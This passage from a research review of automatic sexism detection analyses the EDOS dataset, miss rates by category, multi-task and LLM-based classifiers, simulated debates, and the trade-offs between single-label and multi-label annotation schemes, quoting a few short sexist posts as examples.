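EDOS avoids some of the faults of the older datasets. Its definition of sexism includes implicit abuse, and only a fifth of its posts had to contain a sexist keyword. If detectors still miss subtle sexism in EDOS, a narrow definition is unlikely to be the reason.

Kirk and colleagues found that the ten best systems on the yes/no task all misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test posts. Of these, 100 (61.7%) were sexist posts that the systems had failed to flag. Among those missed posts, 41% were animosity, 34% derogation, 16% prejudiced discussion and 9% threats. Kirk and colleagues found this unsurprising, since animosity is often implicit and threats are usually explicit.

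But these shares depend on how common each category is, and the test set has almost four times as many posts under animosity as under threats. Dividing the missed posts by the number of test posts in each category gives a miss rate:

| Category | Sexist test posts | Missed by all ten systems | Miss rate | Training posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | 16 | 17% | 333 |
| Animosity | 333 | 41 | 12% | 1,165 |
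| Threats | 89 | 9 | 10% | 310 |
| Derogation | 454 | 34 | 7% | 1,590 |
| All sexist posts | 970 | 100 | 10% | 3,398 |

Prejudiced discussion now has the highest miss rate. The systems missed threats at about the average rate, which suggests that detectors don't simply catch explicit sexism and miss the subtle kind.

The number of training examples may explain part of the pattern, but subtlety also seems to matter. Threats and prejudiced discussion have about the same number of training posts, and the systems missed prejudiced discussion, the subtler category, more often. The same is true of the two large categories, where the systems missed animosity more often than derogation. Threats and derogation are both mostly explicit, but the systems missed threats at a higher rate, and derogation has about five times as many training posts. That last comparison rests on small numbers, though. At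 derogation's miss rate, the systems would have missed about seven threats instead of nine.

These rates are also minimums, because they count only posts that all ten systems missed, and any one system will have missed more. But some of these posts may not be sexist, given the labelling errors that Kirk and colleagues found.

Of the 100 shared errors inspected by hand, 52 were sexist posts that the systems had really missed. Some were backhanded compliments, such as "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!" Others were stereotypes told as jokes, like one about a smart car that won't start with the wife in the driving seat. The systems also missed slang, irony and less common insults such as "hag" and "witch". A few posts were quite explicit but phrased as questions, including one that asked how to learn to choke women. Detectors can apparently miss sexism that is obvious to a reader when the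 insult is unfamiliar or the sentence is oddly phrased.

Kirk and colleagues contrast their results with those of HatEval, an earlier contest on detecting hate speech against women and immigrants, where 89.1% of the top three systems' errors were false alarms. They attribute the difference to the subtle and varied sexism in EDOS. Both contests asked for a yes/no decision, so the format alone does not make detectors more likely to miss posts.

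Category labels on the test posts revealed this pattern, but training on such labels might not fix it. The system that came second on the yes/no task, for example, used multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. If those tasks included the EDOS categories, the system learned from finer labels and still missed the same 100 posts.

### Training on categories to improve the yes/no decision

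Multi-task learning is the closest thing to a direct test of the label format. The hypothesis is that a model trained to distinguish threats from stereotypes will learn a better representation of sexism, and so make better yes/no decisions.

Leonardelli and Casula (2023), in *DH-FBK at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, trained the language model RoBERTa on the EDOS posts. All tasks shared the main body of the model, and each had its own output layer. The category tasks had an extra label for non-sexist posts, so the model could learn from every post. The yes/no task had twice the weight of each other task during training.

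Leonardelli and Casula ran each version 12 times. The model's average macro-F1 was 0.826 when trained on yes/no labels alone and 0.831 with the two category tasks added. That gain of 0.005 is smaller than the yes/no model's standard deviation between runs (0.007), and they did not include the yes/no model in their significance tests.

When the model also had to predict how far annotators agreed on each post, its score rose to 0.837. This further gain was about as large as the previous one, although annotator agreement has nothing to do with categories. It made little difference whether the agreement figures came from real annotators or from five classifiers standing in for them.

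The system also did worse on posts that annotators disagreed about. Its F1 for sexist posts was 0.827 on the 3,115 test posts where all three annotators had given the same yes/no answer, and 0.55 on the other 885. Some apparent failures to detect subtle sexism may therefore come from posts that trained annotators couldn't agree on.

Goldzycher (2023), in *CL-UZH at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, found that training on the categories as well did not improve results on the yes/no task. DeBERTa, another language model, scored 0.840 when trained only to answer yes or no. Goldzycher then gave the model a short description of a label along with each post and had it predict whether the description applied. This raised the score to 0.851, even though the description for the yes/no task was little more than the label's name. Training on all the EDOS tasks together left the score at 0.851.

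The comparison separates the effect of the label descriptions from that of the categories. All of the 0.011 gain between the first score and the last came from the descriptions. The same multi-task training more than doubled the scores on the category tasks, so the model could learn from the finer labels, but what it learned didn't improve detection. Goldzycher also pretrained the model on more than 560,000 examples from related tasks, including hate speech, irony and emotion, which raised the yes/no score from 0.850 to 0.858. These figures are averages of only three runs, so differences of a few thousandths may be noise.

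Neither experiment rules out a benefit for subtle sexism in particular, because such a benefit might barely change macro-F1. If a detector with a macro-F1 of about 0.83 missed all 16 of the prejudiced discussions in the table, then learned to catch every one without new false alarms, its macro-F1 would rise by only about 0.006. Leonardelli and Casula's gain of 0.005 could include an improvement of that kind, or could come entirely from fewer false alarms. Finding out would require comparing the miss rates for each category with and without multi-task training.

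### Generating more examples of rare sexism

If detectors miss some kinds of sexism because they have seen too few examples, researchers can generate more. In *Explaining Matters*, Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) had GPT-4o write three variations of existing sexist posts from EDOS. In one version, they asked only for variations. In the other, which they call definition-based data augmentation, they also gave GPT-4o the definition of the post's category so that the new posts would fit it more closely.

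They then trained three models on the enlarged data and combined their answers by vote. Without any generated posts, the combined system had a macro-F1 of 0.8603 on the yes/no task. Khan and colleagues tried each prompt both on the five kinds of sexism that most needed examples and on all 11:

| Prompt | Variations of five rare kinds | Variations of all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Without definitions | 0.8783 | 0.8723 |
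| With definitions | 0.8731 | 0.8769 |

All four versions beat the system without generated posts, by 0.012 to 0.018. The definitions made no consistent difference. They lowered the score by about 0.005 when GPT-4o varied five kinds and raised it by about 0.005 when it varied all 11. Concentrating on rare kinds didn't help consistently either. Khan and colleagues say that definitions bring no particular benefit on the coarser task, and their large gains were on the 11-way task.

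Khan and colleagues did need category labels here to pick out the rare kinds of sexism and match posts with definitions. But the yes/no detectors did about as well when GPT-4o wrote variations of all kinds of sexist posts without being told which kind each was, a method for which yes/no labels would have been enough.

Their best yes/no result, 0.8819, came from a different method. They identified training posts that a first model had got wrong, had a language model analyse each one for tone, context and hidden stereotypes, and added the analysis to the post. For example, "Thank you for all the women who are still sensible" contains no slur and sounds grateful, but according to the analysis it treats sensible women as exceptions. The method targeted subtle sexism by explaining individual posts rather than sorting them into the EDOS categories. But it beat the plain prompt by less than 0.004,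 and the published scores don't show whether the additional correct answers were on subtle posts.

### Large language models and the missing definition

Large language models can classify text as sexist or not without any training on a sexism dataset. If they also often miss subtle sexism, training on yes/no labels can't be the whole explanation.

In *MuSeD*, De Grazia, Pastells and colleagues (2025) tested several such models on 400 Spanish-language videos from TikTok and BitChute, a platform with little moderation. About half of the videos were sexist. The models had to answer "Sí" or "No" to whether each video was sexist, using either the transcript alone or the transcript with images. GPT-4o did best, with 79.5% accuracy from the transcript and 83.5% with images. The smallest models scored between 50% and 61%. De Grazia and colleagues again found that smaller models often missed nuanced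 cases in the later FineMuSe dataset.

About 20% of GPT-4o's errors in MuSeD involved implicit sexism, such as stereotypes. In one video that GPT-4o got wrong, a man demonstrates two ways of sitting and presents one of them as correct for men. The transcript contains little more than "Alpha", "Legs apart" and "Arms relaxed". People also found implicit cases harder. The two teams of annotators agreed less on them (kappas of 0.61 and 0.70) than on the whole dataset (0.83 and 0.85). The 20% doesn't show whether GPT-4o was worse on implicit sexism, or by how much, because it is a share of errors and not a miss rate. If implicit cases also made up about a fifth of the videos, GPT-4o was no worse on them than on the rest.

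Sexism remains hard for newer models to detect. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), which used Claude to classify parliamentary speeches, reports that both people and language models find sexism hard to recognise, and treats its sexism results as less certain than its results on women's suffrage. In *When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025), GPT-5.2 had a macro-F1 of 0.7306 on EDOS, well below the specialised systems from 2023.

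That comparison is unfair to GPT-5.2 because Alajmi and Pergola's prompt told it to classify the text as sexist or not sexist without giving a definition. The specialised systems were trained on thousands of EDOS labels, from which they could learn what its annotators counted as sexist. GPT-5.2 had to guess, so its score is weak evidence of how well it, or the stronger models released since, could apply the EDOS guidelines.

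A separate experiment by Alajmi and Pergola suggests that the definition of sexism matters a great deal. They had Llama-3.3-70B label EXIST tweets in six roles, including a linguist, a psychologist and a woman who had experienced sexism. They added to the prompt in stages and scored each stage with ICM, the main measure in the EXIST contest, on which higher is better. Averaged over the six roles, a fuller description of the person raised the score from 0.44 to 0.45. Adding EXIST's definition raised it to 0.57. Further examples and more detailed rules raised it only to 0.59.

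A model that hasn't been given EXIST's broad definition of "yes" will answer "no" to a woman's account of harassment, which counts as a missed sexist post. Part of the improvement probably came from posts like that. The answer format was yes/no at every stage.

### Sending uncertain posts to a debate

Alajmi and Pergola's full system has the highest yes/no score on EDOS of any system discussed so far. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, first labels each post and estimates its confidence in the label. If the confidence is above a set threshold, the label is final. Otherwise, the post goes to a larger model, which simulates a debate among the six people. Each gives an opinion, responds to the others and may change their mind. The larger model then summarises the debate, and a separate judge model gives the final label. With six roles, each uncertain post takes nine language model calls.

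The small model had a macro-F1 of 0.7824 after ordinary training. Changes to its training raised that to 0.8986, and the debate raised it to 0.9214, so most of the improvement came before the debate. The changes included training on several datasets, giving more weight to the rarer class and adjusting the threshold for a "yes". Alajmi and Pergola report only the combined effect of these changes, so it's impossible to tell which one mattered most. A lower threshold, for instance, makes any detector miss fewer sexist posts but raise more false alarms.

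The debate itself contributed 0.023 on EDOS. On EXIST tweets, the F1 for sexist posts rose by 0.014. These gains also combine the effects of several changes, because an uncertain post gets a much larger model, a detailed definition and several rounds of reasoning at once. A fairer test of the debate would give the same large model the same posts and definition but ask for a single answer.

Even with these uncertainties, the result counts somewhat against the claim that yes/no labels limit detectors. The system beat the 2023 contest's best score by almost 0.05 on a yes/no task, and its debaters did not have to choose a category of sexism.

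This approach may still work poorly on the subtlest posts. Khan and colleagues found that their model had assigned a probability above 0.9 to its answer in most of the errors they examined, so it was usually confident when it was wrong. A debate can't correct such an error if the small model never passes the post on. Alajmi and Pergola do adjust the small model's probabilities to make them more realistic, but they rescale all of them by the same rule, so the sexist compliment that the model most confidently rates as harmless will still be the last to reach the debate.

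## One category per post: multi-class schemes

Multi-class schemes capture some of what a yes/no label leaves out, but they allow only one category per post, and some posts fit two or more. In those cases, annotators follow their guidelines to pick one, while most models use a function called the softmax.

### How the softmax forces a choice

A multi-class model first computes a score for each category, which can be any number. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

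*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*_K))

Here *z*ₖ is the score for category *k*, *p*ₖ is its probability and exp is the exponential function. The probabilities add up to 1, so raising the score of one category lowers the probabilities of all the others.

The invented post "Women are hopeless drivers" is derogation, one of the four EDOS categories, because it belittles women's abilities. A second invented post, "Women's brains aren't built for driving, they're hopeless at it", does the same, but it also claims an innate difference between the sexes, which EDOS puts under animosity. Suppose a model gives a score of 3 to each category that fits and 0 to the rest.

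| Category | "Hopeless drivers": score | Probability | "Brains aren't built": score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Derogation | 3 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Animosity | 0 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Prejudiced discussion | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |

The evidence for derogation is equally strong in both posts, but its probability drops from 0.87 to 0.48 because the second post also contains animosity. The model still has to output one category. If derogation's score in the second post were 3.1 instead of 3, the probabilities would be 0.50 for derogation and 0.45 for animosity, and the model would output only "derogation".

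When a model gives two categories a probability of 0.48 each, it could mean that both apply, or that only one does and the model can't separate them. Alajmi and Pergola use the gap between the two highest probabilities to help decide which posts to send to their simulated debate. Posts of both types can have a small gap, and the debate must still end in one category.

Training adds to the problem. Khan and colleagues use the standard loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the gold category. If the gold label for the second post is "derogation", the loss is −ln(0.48), or about 0.73. Training reduces this loss by raising the score for derogation and lowering the score for animosity, even though the post fits both categories.

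If annotators labelled half of such posts "derogation" and half "animosity", a model that can't distinguish the two groups does best by giving each category a probability of 0.5, and it will be wrong about half the time. If they labelled 80% "derogation", the best probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the model will predict "derogation" every time.

### Tone, behaviour and target

How often a post fits two categories depends partly on what the categories distinguish. *When does a Compliment become Sexist?* (Jha and Mamidi, 2017) sorted tweets by tone into "hostile" for sexism with explicitly negative emotion, "benevolent" for sexism with a positive feeling, and "others" for tweets that weren't sexist.

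They took the hostile and other tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and collected the benevolent ones by searching for phrases such as "like a man" and "smart for a girl". From 95,292 search results they picked out 7,205 benevolent tweets, but only 712 were unique. Three other people then checked the 712, with a kappa of 0.74.

Their best model, the text classifier FastText, scored 0.87 on precision, recall and F1. Since the three figures are identical, 0.87 is probably the share of tweets the model labelled correctly. Labelling every tweet "others" would have scored about 0.71, since 7,129 of the 10,095 unique tweets were in that class.

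One of the two weaker models caught 69% of the benevolent tweets but only 33% of the hostile ones, and the other caught 77% and 65%. If benevolent sexism is harder to spot, both should have caught a larger share of the hostile tweets. The search phrases probably explain this. "Think like man" and "act like man" are among the most common three-word sequences in the benevolent tweets (after removal of words such as "a"), so a model can recognise the class by the phrases that Jha and Mamidi searched for. They acknowledge that their search terms biased the collection.

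Classifying sexism by tone can separate meaningful groups. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, hostile sexism is concentrated in speeches against women's rights and benevolent sexism in speeches for them. But the two classes come from the psychological theory of ambivalent sexism, in which one person can hold both attitudes. A tweet that praises mothers and sneers at career women expresses both, but a three-way tone label can record only one.

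Anzovino, Fersini and Rosso (2018), in *Automatic Identification and Classification of Misogynistic Language on Twitter*, introduced a dataset that two shared tasks used that year. Fersini, Rosso and Anzovino (2018) describe the one at IberEval, on Spanish and English tweets, which attracted 11 teams. *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* covers the Italian and English one. The Evalita task sorted misogynous tweets by behaviour:

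- **Stereotype and objectification:** a fixed, oversimplified idea of women, or a description of their physical appeal
- **Dominance:** a claim that men are superior
- **Derailing:** a justification of abuse, or an attempt to turn the conversation to something more comfortable for men
- **Sexual harassment and threats of violence**
- **Discredit:** slurs against women "with no other larger intention"

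*Hateminers* (2018), a paper by one of the competing teams, states that each tweet "must be classified uniquely" within one of these categories. A separate label recorded whether the target was an individual ("active") or women in general ("passive"). Using two labels avoids some forced choices, because a threat against a named woman can be marked as both a threat and active. It doesn't help with a tweet that combines two behaviours, such as the overview's own example of a threat, which also calls the woman stupid.

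The organisers blame such combinations for the low scores on this part of the task. They write that the wording of different categories can overlap so much that choosing one is "highly subjective" for annotators and therefore for systems. On the English tweets, agreement between annotators was 0.81 on whether a tweet was misogynous and 0.45 on its category. Only two of the 23 English entries beat the simple baseline, and the best had an average macro-F1 of 0.406 across behaviour and target.

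The English test tweets also had a very different mix of categories from the training tweets, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. Discredit made up 57% of the misogynous tweets in training but 31% in the test, while dominance rose from 8% to 27%. A model that had learned to label unclear tweets as discredit would have done badly for that reason alone.

*Let-Mi* (2021), a later dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets, adapts the list by separating threats from sexual harassment and adding "damning", a behaviour inspired by Arabic culture. It still gives each tweet only one label.

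### How Kirk and colleagues built EDOS

EDOS sorts posts by several criteria. Threats are a kind of act and prejudiced discussion is a kind of opinion, while derogation and animosity differ mainly in how explicit the sexism is. Kirk and colleagues wanted the 11 subcategories to be distinct from one another (mutually exclusive) and to cover every sexist post (collectively exhaustive).

A post can fit more than one category even when the categories are distinct. For example, it can threaten a woman in one sentence and deny that discrimination exists in the next.

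The posts came in equal numbers from Gab and Reddit. Kirk and colleagues began with 34 million Gab posts and 42 million Reddit comments from August 2016 to October 2018, and drew a million from each platform. The Reddit million had equal shares from forums for incels, Men Going Their Own Way, men's rights activists and pick-up artists. From each million they then chose 10,000:

- 2,000 that contained a sexist keyword, half of which also had to contain a topical word such as "she" or "girl"
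- 2,000 spread across the range of scores from two models, the toxicity model Perspective and their own detector trained on pooled datasets
- 1,000 on which those two models' scores differed by at least 0.8
- 5,000 chosen by combining topical words with other Perspective scores, such as the one for identity attacks

Two women among the paper's authors and the two most experienced annotators served as the experts who settled disagreements among the 19 annotators. They decided a post's category only when no two of its annotators agreed, so a gold category can stand even if one of the post's three annotators chose something else.

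Kirk and colleagues also tested crowdworkers against the trained annotators, using 200 posts with known answers. On the 57 sexist posts, the crowdworkers' majority vote matched the correct category 28% of the time with four categories and 14% with 11. The trained annotators' majority vote matched it 84% and 72% of the time, respectively. The comparison may overstate the trained annotators' advantage, because they seem to have qualified for the job by doing well on the same 200 posts.

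For each of the 11 kinds, the table lists the number of training posts and the average results of the ten best systems in the 2023 contest on test posts of that kind.

| Category | Kind | Training posts | Labelled correctly | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats of harm | 56 | 48% | Incitement (42%) |
| Threats | Incitement to harm | 254 | 77% | Aggressive attacks (10%) |
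| Derogation | Descriptive attacks | 717 | 60% | Stereotypes (14%) |
| Derogation | Aggressive and emotive attacks | 673 | 64% | Casual slurs (15%) |
| Derogation | Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 200 | 48% | Descriptive attacks (18%) |
| Animosity | Casual gendered slurs | 637 | 64% | Aggressive attacks (28%) |
| Animosity | Innate differences and stereotypes | 417 | 58% | Descriptive attacks (27%) |
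| Animosity | Backhanded compliments | 64 | 33% | Descriptive attacks (20%) |
| Animosity | Condescending explanations or advice | 47 | 11% | Descriptive attacks (32%) |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 75 | 47% | Descriptive attacks (14%) |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting systemic discrimination | 258 | 62% | Descriptive attacks (17%) |

### The best scores in 2023 and since

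A version of Google's language model PaLM won the four-way task in 2023, using a majority vote over six runs. DeBERTa and RoBERTa won the 11-way task. The highest later scores come from Alajmi and Pergola and from Khan and colleagues.

| Task | Best macro-F1 in 2023 | Best later macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 0.87 | 0.92 (Alajmi and Pergola) |
| Four categories | 0.73 | 0.74 (Alajmi and Pergola) |
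| 11 kinds | 0.56 | 0.60 (Khan and colleagues) |

Scores drop from row to row partly because the number of classes differs, so the drop doesn't measure how much worse the systems are at assigning categories. Scores within a row can be compared safely, and the four-way score has barely moved.

The scores for single categories help explain why. The debate raised the four-way macro-F1 of Alajmi and Pergola's small model from 0.628 to 0.742. F1 for prejudiced discussion went from 0.54 to 0.85 and for threats from 0.68 to 0.86. Derogation rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, and animosity fell from 0.56 to 0.52. Derogation and animosity together account for 81% of the test posts.

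Using a different language model, Qwen, for the debaters raised the score for animosity to 0.66 and lowered the score for derogation to 0.61. The two models seem to place the boundary between these categories differently.

Most of the debate's gain on the 11-way task also came from a few posts. The score rose from 0.419 to 0.590, and more than four-fifths of that rise came from backhanded compliments and condescending explanations, which together have 32 of the 970 test posts. F1 for the compliments rose from 0.23 to 0.97, which is surprising because Khan and colleagues report that the three annotators did not all agree on any of that category's 18 test posts.

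### Overlapping definitions and unequal classes

The ten best systems in 2023 labelled 29% of animosity posts as derogation and 20% of derogation posts as animosity. Given the size of each category, that is about 97 animosity posts and 89 derogation posts, together roughly two-thirds of an average system's mistakes in the four-category task.

Kirk and colleagues suspect two causes. The categories may resemble each other, or the systems may favour the categories that were most common in training. They say the classes are so unequal in size that it is hard to tell which, but their published confusion rates allow some rough checks.

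If only class size mattered, a system's mistakes would be spread over the wrong categories in proportion to their size. This is nearly true for prejudiced discussion posts. Derogation makes up 52% of the posts in the other three categories and receives 56% of the mistakes, while animosity makes up 38% and receives 35%. The fit is worse for animosity posts. Derogation makes up 71% of the posts in the other categories but receives 86% of the mistakes, so size explains much of the pattern but not all of it.

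The 11 kinds provide a better test because several large ones are about the same size. Descriptive attacks, aggressive attacks and casual slurs each have between 637 and 717 training posts. Class size therefore can't explain why the systems labelled 27% of stereotypes as descriptive attacks, but only 2% as aggressive attacks and 2% as casual slurs.

The category definitions can overlap. Kirk and colleagues mention stereotypes in their definitions of both derogation and animosity. They note that descriptive attacks involve gendered stereotypes, as the stereotypes under animosity do, but that the attacks are explicitly negative. How negative a stereotype must be to count as an attack is a matter of degree, as the post about women's brains and driving shows.

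Aggressive attacks and casual slurs are also easy to confuse, and again the two classes are nearly equal in size. The systems labelled 28% of casual slurs as aggressive attacks and 15% of aggressive attacks as casual slurs. Aggressive and descriptive attacks are just as close in size, but the systems mislabelled 9% of each as the other. Casual slurs and aggressive attacks share vocabulary, and the definitions separate them by whether the writer uses the slur "to intentionally attack women". This boundary depends on the writer's motive, a criterion Kirk and colleagues had otherwise avoided.

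Annotators had trouble with some of the same distinctions. Khan and colleagues found that the three annotators fully disagreed on 57% of the test posts whose gold label was stereotypes, compared with 19% for casual slurs. Annotators working from written definitions have less reason than a model to favour a category because it is common, so the definitions or the posts themselves are a more likely cause of their disagreement.

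Unequal class sizes still cause problems, mostly by determining which class gets mistaken for the other. The systems labelled 42% of threats of harm as incitement but only 3% of incitement as threats. The training set has 56 threats of harm and 254 posts that incite harm. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would do best to give every such post a 0.18 probability of being a threat and 0.82 of being incitement, so it would always choose incitement. The imbalance alone would matter little if the two were easy to distinguish.

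The systems did worst on the rarest kinds, recognising only 11% of condescending explanations. Descriptive attacks, the largest class, were the most common wrong label for six of the other ten kinds.

One way to separate the causes would be to train on equal numbers of posts from each class and see which confusions remain. Kirk and colleagues recommend such experiments, although they kept the natural imbalance in EDOS because some types of sexism are rarer. With 47 posts in the smallest class, a balanced training set would have 517 posts instead of 3,398, so a drop in performance could come from the loss of data.

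Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o write new posts so that they didn't have to discard any. Their 11-way macro-F1 was 0.521 without generated posts, 0.560 with plain variations and 0.602 when the prompt also included the definition of each kind. More examples helped, and clearer boundaries between kinds seem to have helped about as much again. The second gain may have another cause, though, because the yes/no scores published beside the 0.560 and 0.602 figures came from different choices of which kinds to vary, and the 11-way scores may have too.

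### What one label loses and what it gains

A single category can't record that two kinds of sexism occurred together. EDOS's gold labels don't show how often threats come with insults, or whether stereotypes usually accompany denials of discrimination. The test set has 333 posts labelled as animosity, but other posts could also contain it, because a post with several kinds of sexism may have received a different label. Such combinations are common enough in videos that De Grazia and colleagues list models' difficulty with co-occurring types among their main findings.

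The label also doesn't show how the category was chosen. All three annotators may have agreed, two may have outvoted the third, or an expert may have decided after all three disagreed. Labels produced by models omit this too. When the three models in Khan and colleagues' system all give different answers, the system uses Mistral-7B's, and the output looks the same as if all three had agreed.

Kirk and colleagues published each annotator's labels, so users of EDOS can find posts with split votes. But they can't tell from a split whether the post fits two categories or the annotators disagreed about which one it fits.

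In return, researchers get category counts that add up to the total. The four categories in the EDOS test set together account for all 970 sexist posts, so each has a definite share. A platform can also send each post to one team without deciding what to do about duplicates. Both advantages depend on annotators assigning similar posts to the same category.

### Making the choice by rule

Defenders of single labels can reply that a precedence rule makes the choice consistent by setting which category to use when several apply. Several schemes have something like this. Evalita defines discredit as slurs with no larger intention, which in effect places it last. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus on online gender-based violence in Africa and the Levant, has annotators choose between its top-level categories by the "dominant behavior" in the post.

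Choosing the "dominant" category still requires judgement, since two annotators can disagree about whether a long insult outweighs a short threat. A fixed order, such as "a threat always takes precedence over an insult", requires less judgement and prevents contradictory training labels. If every post with both a threat and an insult has the gold label "threat", a model can learn to give that category a probability close to 1 for such posts.

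A fixed order also takes little effort to apply. An annotator who checks for threats first can stop after finding one, without looking for the other categories. This partly answers the objection that annotators who have already identified every category might as well record them all.

But a consistent rule can produce misleading counts. Suppose 100 posts contain an insult and 20 of them also contain a threat. The fixed order ranks threats above insults, so 80 count as insults. If 40 of the next 100 insulting posts also contain a threat, only 60 count as insults, and a researcher would report a fall in insults that didn't happen.

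Precedence rules also apply only after an annotator has decided that two categories fit. With stereotypes and descriptive attacks, the difficulty often comes earlier, in deciding whether a stereotype is negative enough to count as an attack. Teams can set a convention for such cases and illustrate it in the guidelines, but a model then has to learn that convention.

Alajmi and Pergola's results suggest that general reasoning is a poor substitute for learning from the training posts. EDOS distinguishes blaming a victim from neutrally describing a risk, and their small model had partly learned this distinction from those posts. When the debate decided the uncertain cases instead, F1 for supporting the mistreatment of individual women fell from 0.41 to 0.19. Alajmi and Pergola attribute this to the debaters introducing interpretations that didn't match the annotators' conventions. However, the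 test set had only 21 posts of this kind, so a few changed answers could account for the fall.

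## Several categories per post: multi-label schemes

A multi-label scheme lets annotators assign more than one category to a post, but they have to check every category for each post. This extra work is worthwhile only if posts often fit several categories.

### How often categories overlap

Parikh and colleagues labelled their 13,023 accounts using 23 categories drawn up with a social scientist. *Semi-supervised Multi-task Learning for Multi-label Fine-grained Sexism Classification* (Abburi, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) uses the same data and reports the share of training accounts in each category. Sexual harassment is the most common, at 32%, and gaslighting is the rarest, at 0.1%. The 23 shares add up to 193%, so the average training account has about 1.9 categories.

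In one account, a colleague sees the writer washing a coffee mug before leaving the office and jokes about practising for "home duties". Its labels are role stereotyping, moral policing and hostile work environment. A single label would leave out either what the joke was about or where it happened.

The average of 1.9 may understate the overlap because of how Parikh and colleagues chose their accounts. Two annotators independently labelled most accounts. The dataset includes every account on which they chose exactly the same categories, but only some of the others. Two people are less likely to agree exactly on an account with four categories than on an account with one, so this selection probably removed a larger share of the accounts with several categories.

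But some of the overlap comes from the list itself. Its categories cover what happened (threats), where it happened (hostile work environment) and who did it (internalised sexism, meaning sexism by women). A sexist remark in an office will usually get a workplace label and at least one more for the remark itself. The "pleasing to the eye" remark has three categories, one of which mainly records that a co-worker made it. A scheme could record the setting separately, much as Evalita did with the target, but the remark would still need two categories, hyper-sexualisation and sexual harassment.

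Parikh and colleagues removed one trivial kind of overlap by writing exclusions into six category names, such as "sexual assault (excluding rape)", so that a post given one label doesn't automatically get a broader one too.

### Four ways to build a multi-label model

The five categories used earlier are hyper-sexualisation, sexual harassment, hostile work environment, role stereotyping and threats. The "pleasing to the eye" report belongs to the first three, so its correct label is 11100.

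Binary relevance trains a separate yes/no classifier for each category. One learns from all the accounts to detect hyper-sexualisation, another to detect sexual harassment, and so on. For this report, the five classifiers should output 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. They can produce any of the 32 combinations, including those that never occur in the training data. But each classifier works without the others' outputs, so it can't use the fact that two categories often occur together. Parikh and colleagues object to this limitation and to having to train 14 models.

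Label powerset treats every combination in the training data as a separate class and uses a softmax to pick one. Here 11100 is one class and 11000 is another. The model can learn which combinations are common, but it can't output one that is missing from its training data. If no training account were labelled 11100, the model would have to give this account a wrong label, such as 11000. The method also leaves fewer examples for each class, because an account labelled 11100 doesn't count as an example of 11000, although both involve harassment.

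A classifier chain runs the yes/no classifiers in order and gives each one the earlier predictions along with the text. If an earlier classifier outputs 1 for hyper-sexualisation, the harassment classifier can use that prediction. But a wrong prediction early in the chain can cause errors in later classifiers, and a different order can produce different results.

The fourth method is a shared network, which processes the text once and then computes a score for each category. A function called the sigmoid turns each score into a probability:

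*p*ₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₖ))

Unlike the softmax, this formula for category *k* uses only that category's score. In the earlier example about women's brains and driving, derogation and animosity both had a score of 3, and the softmax gave each a probability of 0.48, whereas the sigmoid would give each 0.95. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, so the network has to learn clearly negative scores for categories that don't apply. The network can still learn links between categories because the outputs share the rest of its layers.

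Parikh and colleagues chose the shared network. Their best version reached a macro-F1 of 0.684 on 14 categories, while their best label powerset model reached 0.479. This isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because they used label powerset only with simpler models, such as logistic regression, and even their simplest neural network scored 0.616.

Aru, Emmolo and colleagues (2024), in *RoBEXedda*, used EXIST tweets to compare a chain with what they call binary relevance. The chain first predicts the share of annotators who answered "not sexist", then uses this prediction to estimate the share who chose each category. The shares are linked because annotators who answer "not sexist" can't choose a category. If 60% answer "not sexist", no category can get more than 40%.

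The chain made almost no difference. Averaged over five training runs, its F1 was 0.610, compared with 0.607 and 0.612 for two versions of the alternative. The alternative was a shared network with six sigmoid outputs, not a set of separate classifiers. Aru and colleagues suggest that it may have captured the links between labels better than the chain did. That is possible for a shared network, but we can't infer from this comparison how separate classifiers would have done.

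### Making rare categories count

Most categories don't apply to most accounts, so a model can get a low error by rarely predicting the uncommon ones. Parikh and colleagues counter this with a weighted version of binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no questions:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*L*) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*y*ᵢⱼ) × [*y*ᵢⱼ ln(*p*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − *y*ᵢⱼ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)]

*w*ⱼ(*v*) = *n* / (2 × number of accounts with *y*ᵢⱼ = *v*)

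- *n* is the number of training accounts, and *i* stands for any one of them.
- *L* is the number of categories, and *j* stands for any one of them.
- *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 if category *j* applies to account *i*, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *p*ᵢⱼ is the model's probability that it applies.
- *w*ⱼ(*v*) is the weight for category *j* when the correct answer is *v*, which is 0 or 1.
- Σ means a sum over all accounts or all categories, and ln is the natural logarithm.

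Only one of the two terms in the square brackets counts for any given label, because the other is multiplied by zero.

Threats appear in 3.9% of the training accounts, so an account with a threat gets a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.039), or about 12.8, and an account without one gets 1 / (2 × 0.961), or about 0.52. If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a threat in an account that contains one, the weighted loss is 12.8 × 2.30, or about 29.5. An equally confident false alarm, with a probability of 0.9 for an account without a threat, has a loss of 0.52 × 2.30, or about 1.2, which is roughly 1/25 as large.

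The weights also change what the probabilities mean. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would output 0.5 for an account with a real 3.9% chance of containing a threat, and 0.86 for one with a real 20% chance. Parikh and colleagues round the probabilities, so an ideal model would label an account as containing a threat whenever it was more likely than average to contain one. That makes sense for finding threats that a person will then check, but it would overestimate how many there are.

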